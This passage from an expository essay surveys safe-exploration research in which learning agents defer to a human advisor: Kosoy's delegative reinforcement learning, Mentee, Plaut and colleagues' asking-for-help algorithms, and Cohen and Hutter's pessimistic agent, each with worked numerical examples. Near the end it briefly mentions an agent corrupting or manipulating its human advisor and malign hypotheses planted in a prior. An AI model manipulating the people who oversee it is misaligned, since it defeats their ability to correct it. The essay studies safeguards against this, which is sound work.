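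The agent delegates when every available action has an expected loss above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the agent delegate more often but make fewer mistakes of its own. A commenter on the essay explains how to balance the two. If the agent's horizon is t steps and the threshold shrinks as t^(−1/x), the agent's own mistakes add up to a loss of order t^(1−1/x). The agent delegates on at most about t^(2/x) steps, and the loss from the advisor's imperfect choices is proportional to the number of those steps. The two losses grow equally fast when x = 3, so the agent delegates on at most about t^(2/3) steps. Ignoring constants, that is at most 100 steps out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million.

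Kosoy proved that the agent's value approaches the best attainable as its horizon grows, whatever weights its prior gives the hypotheses, so a bad prior can delay the agent but not trap it forever. This requires the true hypothesis to be on the list and the advisor to be sufficiently rational under every hypothesis on it. The agent needs no special rule for exploring, because if some policy can learn to do well in every environment in a countable set, a Bayes-optimal agent will too.

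Kosoy calls the assumption about the advisor unrealistically strong. In the example with three actions, the advisor's chance of taking the fatal one must shrink faster than e^(−t^(2/3)), which is already about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at t = 1,000. Kosoy's follow-up, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), let the agent observe rewards and required much less of the advisor, who only had to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take a good one.

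*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an algorithm and explicit bounds for this kind of advisor in Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Each hypothesis now describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. As in Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a block of steps. Before each action, the agent delegates to the advisor if, under some hypothesis it still considers, the advisor would never take that action. It also drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a small cutoff, so that unlikely hypotheses don't make it delegate forever.

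In the two-action example, an advisor who avoids traps would never take B if it were ruinous. An agent that draws "B is safe" and wants to take B therefore delegates the choice to the advisor. If the advisor takes B, the agent can rule out the threat, however much weight it had. But suppose the advisor would take a safe B half the time and keeps choosing A. After seven delegations, the weight on "safe" has fallen from 0.4 to below 0.01. With a cutoff of 0.01, the agent drops that hypothesis and settles on A. If B is safe, the chance of this error is 1 in 128.

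The number of delegations stays small because the agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do. Each delegation is therefore informative, and the agent has only a limited amount to learn. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the horizon grows a hundredfold, but Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations roughly triples. The bound on regret, as a share of the highest possible total, falls to about a third of its earlier value.

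Kosoy noted in 2017 that an adversary who controls part of the prior could still slow down learning, and left bounding the damage to future work. The 2019 bounds cover a special case, in which N hypotheses start with equal weights. If an adversary adds ten hypotheses to ten honest ones, half of the prior is malign, but the worst-case bound on regret grows only about threefold, provided the other quantities in it stay the same. The advisor must also avoid traps under the added hypotheses. The bounds don't cover unequal weights or an infinite list of hypotheses, so they don't limit the damage from malign hypotheses under a simplicity prior.

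### Asking because there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues proved that strongly asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. In response, they designed Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to an advisor, which they call a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much information it would gain by letting the advisor act for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

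The rule resembles Inq's, except that Inq follows the most informative policy it can find, while Mentee considers only what it expects the advisor to do. Suppose Mentee gives a weight of 0.6 to "B is ruinous" and expects the advisor to take B half the time. It would then expect to gain 0.49 bits of information about B by letting the advisor act once. With the settings from Cohen and colleagues' experiment, Mentee would defer on at least 2% of steps. If the advisor actually takes B half the time when asked, it will first take B within about 80 steps on average.

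Mentee defers to the advisor even though it estimates that the advisor is quite likely to ruin it. The designer decided to trust the advisor, so the agent's prior can't change that decision.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, for agents with a bounded horizon, the probability of deferring approaches zero and the value of Mentee's policy eventually at least matches that of the advisor's. As with BayesExp and Inq, the agent eventually has little left to learn, in this case from the advisor. It can then predict how well the advisor's policy would do, and it would switch to that policy if its own were worse.

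Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The advisor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. All the learning agents planned six steps ahead with γ = 0.99, and initially considered a wall, a trap, a dispenser and an empty space equally likely in each cell.

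Mentee earned more reward on average over 20 runs than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its own advisor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on 6.7% ± 2.5% of steps, and it lost reward on some of them because the advisor led it away from a dispenser. The experiment is good evidence that a clumsy but safe advisor can help, though few real advisors know where every trap is. It doesn't test whether an advisor can help an agent overcome a false fear, since no agent started with a dogmatic prior.

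Mentee also learns nothing about B from the advisor's choice to take or avoid it. Because its beliefs about the advisor and the environment are independent, it learns only from the results when the advisor takes B. If its weight on ruin were 0.4 instead of 0.6, it would take B itself whenever it didn't defer, even if the advisor had chosen A a hundred times in a row. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is safe only when it explores. It may still destroy itself while doing what it thinks is best.

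### How often an agent has to ask

An agent could also rely on the similarity between situations instead of a prior over environments. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a new situation, described by n numbers, in each round. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never observes payoffs and learns only by asking what the advisor would do.

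Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent copies in one situation what the advisor did in another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is lower than the advisor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Even so, they prove that an agent that asks for advice on a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the advisor could have avoided it with certainty.

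To see why, suppose situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and divide this range into a million equal sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen by a coin toss, is safe. The other is slightly dangerous, most of all in the middle of the section. With L = 1, its average risk is one in four million. Suppose the agent faces 100 million rounds and can ask the advisor 100,000 times. It learns which action is safe in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it chooses wrongly about 45 million times. The risks add up to about 11, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

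That advisor follows a rule with a million unrelated parts. The agent can do much better if the rule comes from a known class that an ordinary learner could master when mistakes are harmless. Rules that act whenever a reading exceeds some cutoff form such a class, provided the readings don't cluster too tightly. The agent keeps a weighted list of possible rules, updates it by asking the advisor at random times, and usually follows a rule from the list. It also asks before taking any action that the advisor has not taken in a sufficiently similar situation. The random questions limit how often the agent errs, and the similarity check limits the harm from each error.

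As the run gets longer, both the share of rounds in which this agent asks the advisor and its total regret approach zero. Regret here means the advisor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's. Learning theory ordinarily requires only that regret per round approach zero, but an agent could meet that requirement and still cause a catastrophe. Total regret can shrink because the agent knows the run's length in advance and sets a stricter standard of similarity for a longer run.

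The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible changes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) showed in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, under similar assumptions. They compare the total rewards that the advisor and the agent earn when each runs separately from the same starting state. An agent in a trap that the advisor avoided does not count as a success by this measure, though it did under asymptotic optimality.

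The proof builds on the earlier result. Whenever the agent acts differently from the advisor, it may end up in worse states, but it can't lose more than all the reward in a run of T steps. If the total chance of such harm approaches zero as T grows, so does the expected loss divided by T. Regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the advisor both shrink at a rate of about T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The next table shows this rate as a share of all steps.

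| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a question, for a million steps | Share of steps with a question, for a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

For a robot whose situation takes hundreds of numbers to describe, the guarantee doesn't rule out questions at nearly every step. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that giving the agent some data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which is still an unsolved problem in practice.

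This agent has no prior over environments, so a dogmatic prior can't trap it. But it is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the advisor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward even with an advisor who acts optimally only some of the time.

### Caution on purpose

All these agents use advice to overcome caution or to make exploration safer. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead designed an agent that is cautious on purpose and relies on an advisor for anything new. The agent adds hypotheses to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across the hypotheses in that set.

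Suppose the agent gives weight 0.97 to "B is safe" and 0.03 to "B is ruinous". With β = 0.95, it considers only the first hypothesis and takes B. With β = 0.98, it considers both, and the worst case for B is 0, so it stays with A. It would stay with A even if A yielded 0.01 and B yielded 1, although a Bayes-optimal agent would then take B.

To decide whether to ask the advisor, the agent randomly draws one environment and one model of the advisor according to their weights. It asks when the modeled advisor would earn more in that environment than the agent's own worst case by at least a random margin. It also asks when every action has a worst case of zero. Suppose the agent with a weight of 0.6 on ruin expects the advisor to take B half the time. If β is 0.95, the agent's own worst case is 0.5, from A. It draws "B is safe" 40% of the time, and then values the advisor's policy at 0.75, which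 is 0.25 more than its worst case. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it is below 0.25 one time in eight, so the agent asks on about 5% of steps.

Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its advisor and asks less and less often. Cohen and Hutter also proved a guarantee about events that have never happened before. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause such an event unless the advisor has caused it first. Designers don't have to describe the event, as long as a program within the computing limits set for the agent's hypotheses could recognise it.

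The proof uses a threat much like the one in the dogmatic prior. For any such event, the agent's list of hypotheses includes a twin of the true environment whose reward is 0 forever after the event. The two environments make the same predictions until the event happens, so the ratio of their weights, c, stays constant until then. While the agent considers the twin, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. If the true environment starts with weight w, the probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/(cw).

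If the twin's program is ten bits longer than the true one, c is about 1/1,000. To keep the chance below 1%, β must then be about 0.999995 if w is 0.5, and within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1 if w is one in a million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the advisor act alone at first, so that the truth has gained weight by the time the agent takes over.

The agent can still improve on its advisor. In one of the paper's examples, the advisor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But the agent had already seen the advisor take that action. If the advisor would never take B, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take it either.

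### When the advice is poor

An advisor may fall into the trap. A commenter on Kosoy's 2017 essay asked whether even a fairly rational advisor would do so eventually. Kosoy replied that the theorem assumes a more careful advisor for each longer horizon, so the total risk still approaches zero. An advisor with a fixed rate of error is more dangerous. If B is fatal and the advisor takes it by mistake once in 1,000 requests, ten requests carry a 1% risk of ruin, and 1,000 carry a 63% risk. The agent may ask infinitely often even if its probability of asking approaches zero, as it does for Mentee, so that condition alone doesn't make such an advisor safe.

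The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues don't cover the advisor's own mistakes, because regret measures only how much worse the agent does than the advisor. If the advisor is sure to cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent that also causes one has little regret. They reply that it may be better to abandon an important application if it has no advisor who is almost always safe.

The advisor doesn't have to recognise every danger, though. Cohen and Hutter object to other safety schemes that rely on a person to veto a machine's dangerous actions, because the person may not realise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster. But that person is unlikely to carry out such a series by accident, and their agent requires only this.

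A timid advisor is safe but may be of little use. If the advisor always takes A, Mentee can meet its guarantee by earning 0.5 forever, even if B is safe and pays 1. Kosoy's agent needs an advisor who takes the best action with some minimum probability, and a low probability makes learning slow and risky. Suppose the advisor takes a safe B once in 100 requests and a fatal B once in 1,000. The agent then needs about 100 requests on average to see the advisor take a safe B. If B is fatal, 100 requests carry about a 10% risk of ruin.

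Someone may also corrupt the advisor or the channel through which advice arrives. Kosoy's 2017 theorem allows for this, even when the agent itself manipulates a human advisor. But the theorem requires that corruption can be avoided for a long time with little loss, and that the advisor tries to avoid it as if the agent would do the worst possible thing afterwards. Kosoy considers this second requirement much too strong, since by the time corruption happens the agent may have learned enough to notice it and continue without advice.

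The hardest case for an agent with a false fear is an advisor who shares it. Suppose B is safe but the advisor believes it is fatal, so takes it only once in 1,000 requests. An agent that thinks the advisor is informed will probably see ten choices of A in a row and raise its weight on ruin from 0.6 to 0.9993. In the river game, an accuser who asked other accusers for advice would have the same problem.

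Kosoy's 2017 essay also covers advisors who are uncertain about the environment. If the agent believes that the advisor's probabilities are well calibrated, it learns to act optimally according to them. It therefore adopts the advisor's unjustified fears along with the justified ones. Kosoy argues that this is about the best one can expect when nobody can tell beforehand whether an action is safe. The agent at least makes full use of what its designer knows, without the designer having to write it all into a prior.

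An agent can protect itself somewhat by doubting the advisor. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the advisor is informed and a 50% chance that the advisor is superstitious and would avoid B whether or not it is safe. After the advisor chooses A ten times, the agent assigns a probability of only 0.75 to ruin. Asking the same advisor again would barely change this, because the agent already believes that if B is safe, the advisor must be superstitious. To learn more, it would need an advisor whose belief about B came from a different source.
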